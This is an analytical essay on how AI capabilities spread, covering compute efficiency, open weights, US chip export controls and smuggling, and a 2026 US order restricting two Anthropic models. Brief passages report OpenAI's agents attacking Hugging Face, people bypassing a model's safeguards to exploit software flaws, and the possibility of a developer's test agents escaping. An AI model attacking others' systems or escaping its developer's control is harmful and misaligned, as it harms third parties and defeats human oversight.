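Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give a reason for some optimism in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Cheaper training lets more developers reach a given capability, which they call the access effect. It also lets every developer, including the leader, get more out of the compute it already has, which they call the performance effect. The companies that spend most therefore stay ahead and will usually be the first to discover a dangerous capability. They can warn the government and help build defences before others catch up.

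By the rough calculation above, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in 2.1 years at r = 3 if neither buys more chips. If both also triple their compute every year, it would take about one year, because the follower's effective compute would grow ninefold annually. The leader would improve in the meantime, so the follower would stay about a year behind.

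Closed models reached the new capabilities first in both Epoch's and AISI's tests, which supports Pilz, Heim and Brown on the order of events. But the measured lags were four to seven months, much shorter than a year. Either r is well above 3, or the gap in compute is smaller than tenfold, or the followers gain from the leaders' answers and ideas as well as from cheaper training. Governments therefore cannot assume that a head start will last a year.

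It also helps only if the leader looks for dangerous capabilities, reports them and keeps its own model under control. OpenAI was a leader in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Pilz, Heim and Brown recognise that the leader could itself cause harm, so they want governments to oversee the largest developers.

What defenders can do with a few months depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, they can use the strongest model to find a flaw, write a fix and get it to users before attackers have a comparable model. Getting the fix to users is often the slowest step, and a hospital with old software that nobody updates doesn't benefit. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updated browser. It did this for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A published fix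 shows an attacker where the flaw is, so whether six months of preparation protects users may depend on the days between publishing a fix and installing it.

In biology, a few months would help defenders even less. People cannot be patched like software, and developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine usually takes far longer than the measured lags. Defenders could screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment, but they would need to start well before a model was ready.

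A head start also helps only the people who get access early enough to use it. In November 2026, seven months after AISI had tested Mythos Preview, an official described CERT-In's experiments with Claude Mythos. If the lag is four to seven months and CERT-In began shortly before the official spoke, India got access when the time to prepare was nearly over.

### The case for open weights and the case for restricting them

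For India, the strongest argument for open weights is independence from foreign providers. A ministry can also adapt an open-weight model to Indian languages. AISI adds that some safety research requires access to weights.

Open-weight models are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. That difference would matter to an Indian start-up that processes millions of documents. American companies benefit too. According to China's Commerce Ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models.

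Supporters also say that open models help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model Hugging Face used against OpenAI's agents was GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more.

Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, quoted in the same article, calls this overstated and says that developers should not publish dangerous capabilities. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital cannot. He has the better argument where defenders are slow, but Hugging Face's experience shows that closed models can fail defenders too. A provider could solve that problem without publishing the weights by giving verified security teams fewer restrictions.

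Most open-weight models do not pose this dilemma. A model that translates government forms or reads X-rays is of little use to an attacker, and restricting it would do India much harm for almost no gain in safety. The case for restriction concerns the few models that give substantial new help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Because publication is irreversible, releasing one of these models by mistake is worse than needlessly delaying it for months.

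A developer could publish such a model in stages. It could remove the most dangerous material from the training data, let outsiders test the finished model, and offer it through a controlled service for several months while defenders prepared. It would publish the weights only if the tests and early use revealed no serious danger. But if Z.ai waited six months and Moonshot published an equally capable model in the meantime, the delay would protect nobody. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly does not cover open-weight models.

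India cannot make Chinese or American developers delay releasing their models, but it does subsidize computing for Indian developers. It could require any subsidized developer that plans to publish a model's weights to have the model independently tested for dangerous capabilities first. This would be a small burden now, while Indian models are well behind the frontier, and Indian testers would gain experience before the country had a model dangerous enough to withhold.

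## Do export controls on chips slow the spread of AI?

Model weights, answers and research ideas cross borders as data, but chips have to go by lorry or plane, and a server with eight Nvidia H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country that relies on foreign ones has to keep buying them, and the seller can refuse each time.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. The United States claims authority under its foreign direct product rule over many goods made abroad with American technology or software. It can therefore require a licence to ship an advanced chip from Taiwan to China, even if neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

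### From the first ban to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and the rate at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which kept the same calculation speed but exchanged data more slowly, and legally sold them in China for about a year.

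The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023, saying it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips that were "critical for military advantage". Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's calculation speed but slightly faster memory, so it is much better at running a finished model than at training one. In December 2024, BIS also restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says those rules aim to delay China's advanced AI and impair its chip industry.

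In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20. Nvidia said the government was worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later, the administration agreed to allow sales again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and linked the decision to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns.

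Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed sales of the H200, which calculates more than six times as fast as the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped to slow China's push for self-sufficiency in chips while still denying it Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin generations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of those to American customers, and buyers had to prevent unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely. The United States also collected a 25 per cent tariff.

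Few H200s reached mainland China. In July 2026 a senior US Commerce Department official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the main obstacle was getting the Chinese government's approval. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that it approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 H200s under its American licence, but most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

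On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China but gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the previous quarter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, but an H200 normally costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either most of the waiting chips were unsold or the Reuters figure is too high.

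Banning chip sales to China leaves Chinese developers with fewer chips, but it also gives Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Allowing sales reverses both effects, and the additional chips help Chinese developers train better models. The US has tried both policies, and China has weakened the case for sales by restricting chip imports to protect its own manufacturers.

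### India's quota

The Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have extended licensing to the whole world. It would have let close allies buy freely, kept the bar on China and other countries under American arms embargoes, and put everyone else, including India, in a second tier with a quota. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the commerce secretary wanted to keep the best technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided".

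The quota was 790 million units of total processing performance per country, or about 50,000 high-end chips, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Total processing performance is a chip's calculation speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with, and an H100 has just under 16,000 units. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances. Universities and others with small orders did not need a licence. Under a separate limit, large cloud companies could place no more than 7 per cent of their worldwide AI capacity in any one second-tier country, according to BusinessToday's *Geopolitics of GPUs*.

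The IndiaAI Mission alone had about 40,000 processors by February 2026. Some were less powerful than an H100 and would have used less of the quota, but private Indian companies would have had to compete for what was left. India would have had enough chips to train good models, but would have needed American permission to build a computing industry on the scale its government wants.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. BIS called the requirements burdensome, the research firm Kharon reported. Companies with data-centre projects in India, Malaysia and Brazil had lobbied against the rule, according to the National Law Review. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. The repeal also removed a licensing requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Holland &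 Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

India has since received assurances about chips, but no guaranteed supply. In February 2026, India and the United States said in an interim trade agreement that they would "significantly increase trade in technology products", naming graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells (The Indian Express, *India-US trade pact expands GPU access, data centre investment opportunities*). An analyst quoted by BusinessToday read this as a sign of stable policy and "not a legally binding commitment". India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group meant to secure supply chains for chips and AI, two months after being left out of its launch (Laskar, *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition, signs joint statement on AI partnership*). In November it joined a related declaration in San Francisco that covers chips, minerals, energy and manufacturing (Outlook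 India, *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

American policy on the H20 changed twice within four months, so India has reason to treat these assurances cautiously. It has no factory that makes comparable chips, and a future president could bring back a quota.

### Smuggled chips

In the best-known estimate of smuggling, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). It extrapolated from known cases with a probabilistic model, so the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how many smugglers have not been caught. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the computing capacity for AI training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

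Epoch AI instead adds up public allegations of diverted or missing chips. By the end of 2025 these came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s, a quarter of the compute that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. Epoch warns that the true total could be higher or lower, because most of the allegations are unproven in court and other smuggling has probably gone unnoticed.

Prosecutors have proved far less smuggling than CNAS estimates. In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that the company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, under 4 per cent of CNAS's median estimate for 2024 alone. According to the prosecutors, workers in the same network replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, Sandkyan.

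In a larger case in March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and two other men with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers. According to the indictment, servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025, and the men set up dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

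Gregory Allen, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, had already described a similar trick to Congress. Smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had sent to China and put the copies on other machines. Chips are easy to count at the factory, but an inspector who later reads only the labels may count the wrong machines.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, shows how hard it can be to establish whether chips reached China. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and denies sending any to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties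 to a former Megaspeed executive. The government had still not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist by then. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

### Rented chips

Megaspeed also rents computing capacity to Chinese companies, and until recently this appeared to be legal. A Chinese developer that could not import a Blackwell chip could use one in Malaysia over the internet. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider does not ship anything to the customer.

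The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access to AI chips could account for a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Ryan Fedasiuk, an American policy researcher, told Hindustan Times that the White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Blackwell servers in Thailand (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*).

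BIS issued a rule targeting remote access to GPUs on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The limit applies to one centre or to several linked ones. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. Sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also require a licence, with an exception for American companies.

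Twelve million units is about 750 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, that many chips could do the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3 in a little over four months. The rule therefore still permits a Chinese company to rent enough chips to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best in the world at the end of 2024. Training a current frontier model on them would take years. Renting 750 chips in each of ten separate data centres would help a company serve more customers, but it would not speed up training much, because chips working on the same training run have to exchange data constantly.

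BIS may have to defend the rule in court. It now says its 2023 rule already banned such rentals, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks as retroactive. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but the Senate has not.

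India is not one of the five named countries, so it may attract investors who would otherwise have built in Malaysia. But an Indian data centre that rented thousands of Nvidia chips to a Chinese company would come under the worldwide part of the rule. Fedasiuk expects Washington to want assurance that chips in India do not train models for restricted Chinese companies, and thinks basic checks on customers could provide it. Those checks may be harder than he suggests, since a customer can hide behind a subsidiary or reseller.

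### Have the controls held Chinese developers back?

Chinese developers have said that a lack of computing power holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company and that money never had been. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said that the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. A month later Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much compute and that serving customers used up most of Alibaba's. After the November rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express.

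A company that has fallen behind may blame a chip shortage as an excuse, but these companies also acted as if they were short of chips. The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report that they were trying to secure capacity in overseas data centres before the rule came out.

The main evidence that the controls don't work is how good Chinese models are. DeepSeek's R1 caused a shock in January 2025, when Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underneath R1, on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. DeepSeek's success shows that the first rule was badly drafted and that the company used its chips well. It is weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed, because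 developers can keep using chips they bought before those rules for years.

Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported in November 2026 that numerical patterns in the published weights of newer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group suggest that the companies trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Other researchers need to check his method, and it cannot show whether a company smuggled its chips or rented them abroad. If he is right, the controls had serious gaps, but the companies still needed American chips, so their models would be poor evidence that China can do without them.

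China's own chip industry has grown under the controls. James reports that domestic chips now dominate the Chinese market, though more because both governments have kept Nvidia out than because of how many chips China can make. In June 2025, the head of BIS estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's best machines, and limits on high-bandwidth memory also hold them back. The controls on finished chips have probably helped Huawei find customers, while those on machines and memory have limited how many chips it can supply. China was trying to become self-sufficient in chips years before 2022, so the controls can at most have sped up that effort.

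### How much delay?

Nobody can observe a China that had free access to American chips, so any estimate of how long the controls delay Chinese developers rests on assumptions. Suppose the controls leave these developers with 1/k of the compute they would otherwise have, and their effective compute (the number of chips multiplied by how efficiently developers use them) grows by a factor of g each year. They will reach a given capability t = ln k / ln g years later than they would have without the controls. If the number of chips and the efficiency of their use both triple every year, g is 9. Halving their compute would then delay them by about four months, and cutting it to a tenth would delay them by just over a year.

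By the same formula, if smuggling raised China's compute by a quarter, as Epoch's count of allegations implies, it shortened the delay by about five weeks. If rented chips make up a quarter of China's compute and the new rule cuts them all off, the delay grows by about seven weeks. Both figures are probably too low for frontier models, because developers are likely to use their best smuggled and rented chips for their most ambitious training runs.

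The delay grows if the controls reduce the number of chips China adds each year. If American developers tripled their compute annually and Chinese developers only doubled theirs, the gap would grow by about eight months over three years. The supply of machines and memory may therefore matter more in the long run than any single shipment of H200s. Chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China also go to other buyers. Nvidia told investors that the November rule would not reduce its revenue because it had more orders than it could fill, and many of those orders come from American developers.

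A delay of some months to about a year fits both the developers' complaints and the strength of their models. It is also roughly what American officials said they wanted in 2024, when they spoke of delaying China's AI. The evidence does not show that the controls can prevent a Chinese company from reaching a capability that an American one already has. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, lag by only months, and some of that lag would exist without the controls.

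Once a model is finished, the controls do very little to contain it. A criminal with a compressed open-weight model needs only one good chip, and no export rule can keep every such chip out of reach. The controls still limit how many copies a company can run at once, which matters for a service with millions of users or for running large numbers of agents. A chip shortage may encourage Chinese developers to publish their weights, since people who download a model run it on their own hardware. In that case the controls would delay a dangerous capability in China and then help it spread elsewhere.

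## What happened when the United States closed two models to foreigners?

Chip controls do little to contain a finished model, but a government can forbid a developer to let foreigners use it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. India had been asking for access to an earlier version of Mythos since April.

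### India asks for access

That earlier version, Mythos Preview, was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release. The company offered it only to vetted organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool. The first members included Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon Web Services, but no Indian company.

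By 17 April the payment firms One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs had asked Anthropic to let them test Mythos on their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). That month the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, to discuss the danger to banks. She told the Indian Banks' Association to set up a joint system to respond to attacks, and a panel led by the chairman of the State Bank of India began to assess the risk.

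Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* explains why banks were a particular concern. Hundreds of millions of Indians depend on the financial system, and banks are slow to install fixes because they can't easily take their systems offline. Access to Mythos would help a bank find its flaws sooner, but it would not make it easier to stop the payment system for repairs.

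In May the Indian government was discussing with Washington how to join Project Glasswing. It also wanted Anthropic to run Claude models on servers in India, which the company had not promised to do.

Anthropic then extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including India. On 7 June, The Indian Express (2026) named four government bodies that were "understood to have received" access: CERT-In, the cyber crime centre I4C, the centre that protects critical infrastructure, and a digital platform of the telecom department. The newspaper quoted an anonymous official. Anthropic had said that new members must meet its security requirements before getting access.

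### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The company faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government was worried that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use its ability to find software flaws to carry out attacks.

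The department normally restricts exports through published rules, but it can also privately notify a single company, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, that certain exports need a licence. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that such letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The government could therefore act within days of a release, but no other department had to check its reasoning.

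The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, through the concept of a "deemed export". If an engineer in Texas shows controlled technology to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to India. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost the right to use the models too.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two new steps in the Commerce Department's reasoning. The January 2025 diffusion rule had covered model weights, but the department now treated the model itself as controlled technology. It also treated remote access to the model as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the customer received neither the technology nor the source code.

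The letter relied partly on a rule about foreign military intelligence. That rule applies to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered Canadians and Indians too. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because the department withdrew it so soon, the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

Anthropic says it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An online account may show an email address, a payment card and a rough location, but none of these proves citizenship. Judging by location would mistake an American in Delhi for a foreigner and an Indian in Texas for an American. Export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a passport check alone would have wrongly blocked some people. Many people also use Claude through another company's product, so Anthropic has no direct contact with them. With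 several months' notice, it might have made business customers check their own staff, but the order took effect immediately.

### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. But *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the letter mentioned possible use by Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Both accounts can be right if the letter named a danger without giving the evidence for it.

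The company said it had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It doubted that any developer could make safeguards that nobody could bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

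Anthropic later tested other models on the Amazon researchers' findings that had alarmed the government. In one case, Fable 5 had shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including older Claude models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If these tests are right, the order did not keep that ability from anyone.

But Anthropic was judging its own product, and these tests covered only what the Amazon researchers had tried. A person with more time might have got something worse out of Fable 5. An administration official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that other models were not national security threats because they were not above the level set by Mythos. Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos, which is a reason to treat it differently from those other models, but only if people could reach the abilities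 its safeguards were meant to block.

Kessler said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and that its testing centre, CAISI, carries out such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders cannot resolve this discrepancy without seeing the government's evaluation.

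Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve sets of questions on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the Commerce Department had tested them all against the same standard. These questions matter most for containment, because closing one model achieves little if people can get the same help from another.

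### How the order ended

The department relented in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed closed. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

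On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, citing commitments from Anthropic that Baran (2026) describes in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company had agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on releasing current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The department could bring back the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

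Anthropic had also trained a filter which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, computing power for the government's tests, and quick warnings when someone finds a serious way round the safeguards.

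Fable 5 began to return to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners at home and abroad. So the end of the licence requirement did not immediately give foreign defenders access to Mythos 5.

The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that OpenAI complied, but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". Forkast's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46%* puts the number of partners at about 20. The limit was temporary, and spending data published in August showed that the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made up a quarter of the tokens (the units in which developers measure and sell text) that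 businesses bought from OpenAI.

President Trump's order of 2 June had made government review of new models voluntary. After the Anthropic letter, developers had good reason to think refusing would be risky. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. One person quoted by Axios called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". India's IT ministry had published its permission rule in March 2024, so companies could at least read it and object before the ministry dropped it. The American version depended on private letters and requests, so developers have more difficulty knowing in advance what the government will allow.

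### Did customers move to Chinese models?

American companies did use more Chinese models that summer, many of them open-weight, but the shutdown was probably not the main reason.

The start-up Lindy seems to have moved to a Chinese model because of cost rather than the shutdown, but the two causes are easy to confuse. *Explained* (Lakshmi T, 2026) lists Lindy among the companies that moved to Chinese models during the shutdown. However, *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* (Škvorc, 2026), an account of the move by one of Lindy's engineers, was last updated on 9 June, three days before the order. Lindy's chief executive said in Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that the company was spending more on Anthropic than on its payroll, and that DeepSeek's model cost a tenth as much.

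OpenRouter is a service that lets developers switch between hundreds of models. In the last week of June, its users consumed 25 trillion tokens from Chinese models, more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78 per cent more than from American ones, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. But Chinese models had already overtaken American ones several times since February, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which developers adopted very quickly, within days of the order. We therefore can't tell from the June increase how many people switched to Chinese models because of the shutdown.

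The pattern is similar for American companies alone. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese models had made up more than 30 per cent of their tokens on OpenRouter in every week since 8 February, peaking at 46 per cent. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives a later figure of about 60 per cent. If the shutdown had been the main cause, the share should have fallen after Fable 5 returned, although some customers who had already done the work of switching might have stayed away.

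The shift was also smaller in money than in tokens. By Nikkei Asia's figures, American models supplied about 14 trillion tokens in the last week of June, so Chinese models had 64 per cent of the two countries' combined total. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading American ones. If that discount held across all the traffic, Chinese models accounted for about 15 to 42 per cent of spending on the two countries' models.

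Ramp, an American company that tracks its business customers' spending, found a much smaller shift. The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms offering open and Chinese models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July, according to *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points in July to 43.5 per cent, more than any rival's. Fable 5 accounted for only 6 per cent of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, and the company's older models stayed online, so most customers could carry on working.

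Neither Ramp's customers nor OpenRouter's users represent all buyers. OpenRouter attracts engineers who can change models easily, while Ramp's figures include firms that pay for a subscription. Neither dataset shows why customers switched. The shutdown gave companies another reason to use models that Washington cannot withdraw, but there is no reliable count of how many acted on it.

### India after the shutdown

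India is Anthropic's second-largest market, and calls for sovereign AI began there almost at once. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* that the investor Mohandas Pai asked for ₹50,000 crore a year for advanced technology and AI. That is nearly five times the whole budget of the IndiaAI Mission. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, declared that "Globalization is dead", according to Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.'s Call for Sovereign AI*.

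Others drew a different lesson. Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models* notes that Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the Tata group's chairman, want India to concentrate on building applications. Both men have close ties to companies that sell this kind of work, and Tata Consultancy Services is an Anthropic partner. Their position still makes sense for a company that can quickly switch models, but it is riskier for a public service that depends on a single foreign model.

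The government asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy and recommend ways to make the country more self-reliant, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, which cites The Economic Times. It also sought assurances from Washington. OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) describes high-level talks in late June about preventing sudden cut-offs, and records no actual harm to Indian services.

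The local hosting that India had requested in May would not have helped. A model running on a server in Mumbai is still Anthropic's model, and the order covered foreign users wherever the server was. Local hosting can keep Indian data in the country, but India would have to hold the weights itself to have the right to keep using the model.

On 13 July, Krishnan of the IT ministry said that India was still negotiating for access to Mythos and that American export restrictions were an obstacle. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that CERT-In had set up a "war room" where staff used other models to find and fix flaws in software. Officials estimated that these models had 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities. Krishnan described the work as a "dry run" for when India got access.

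This seems to contradict The Indian Express, which five weeks earlier had listed CERT-In among the agencies with access. The reports may refer to different models. Lakshmi T points out that Glasswing gave Indian organisations Mythos Preview, whereas the United States had restored Mythos 5 only to selected American ones. The June order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so the order should not have stopped CERT-In from using Mythos Preview.

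But an agency that was already using Mythos Preview would hardly have needed a dry run with weaker models. More likely, Anthropic had accepted CERT-In into the programme by June, but the agency still had security checks or formal steps to complete. The other three Indian bodies may have started earlier, since Krishnan described only CERT-In's work. No official has publicly reconciled the two accounts. CERT-In eventually got access, and by November it was using Mythos in small experiments.

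### How much can a ban on access contain?

The June order took effect within hours, which would have been impossible with an open-weight model. A government that learns of a serious danger in a closed model can have it switched off while the developer investigates. That strengthens the case for waiting to publish the weights of the most dangerous models.

Nationality was a poor basis for the order. The order was meant to keep the models from foreign spies, but it also cut off American companies and the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to repair software. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected. On 26 June the department instead approved named organisations along with their foreign staff, much as Anthropic had already done through Glasswing. Vetting organisations takes longer than blocking everyone, but it can keep a model from unvetted users without taking it away from the people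 who protect hospitals and banks.

The case provides less evidence about whether such a ban can contain a capability for long. Nobody knows whether the order prevented a serious attack using Fable 5 in those 18 days. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months on cyber tasks, so 18 days is also too short to see whether rivals would have caught up during a longer ban. A longer ban might also have driven away many more customers.

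Anthropic also cooperated immediately, though it thought the order was wrong. A company with less to lose in the United States might have ignored it. And a ban on foreign customers would not have stopped a developer's own test agents from escaping.

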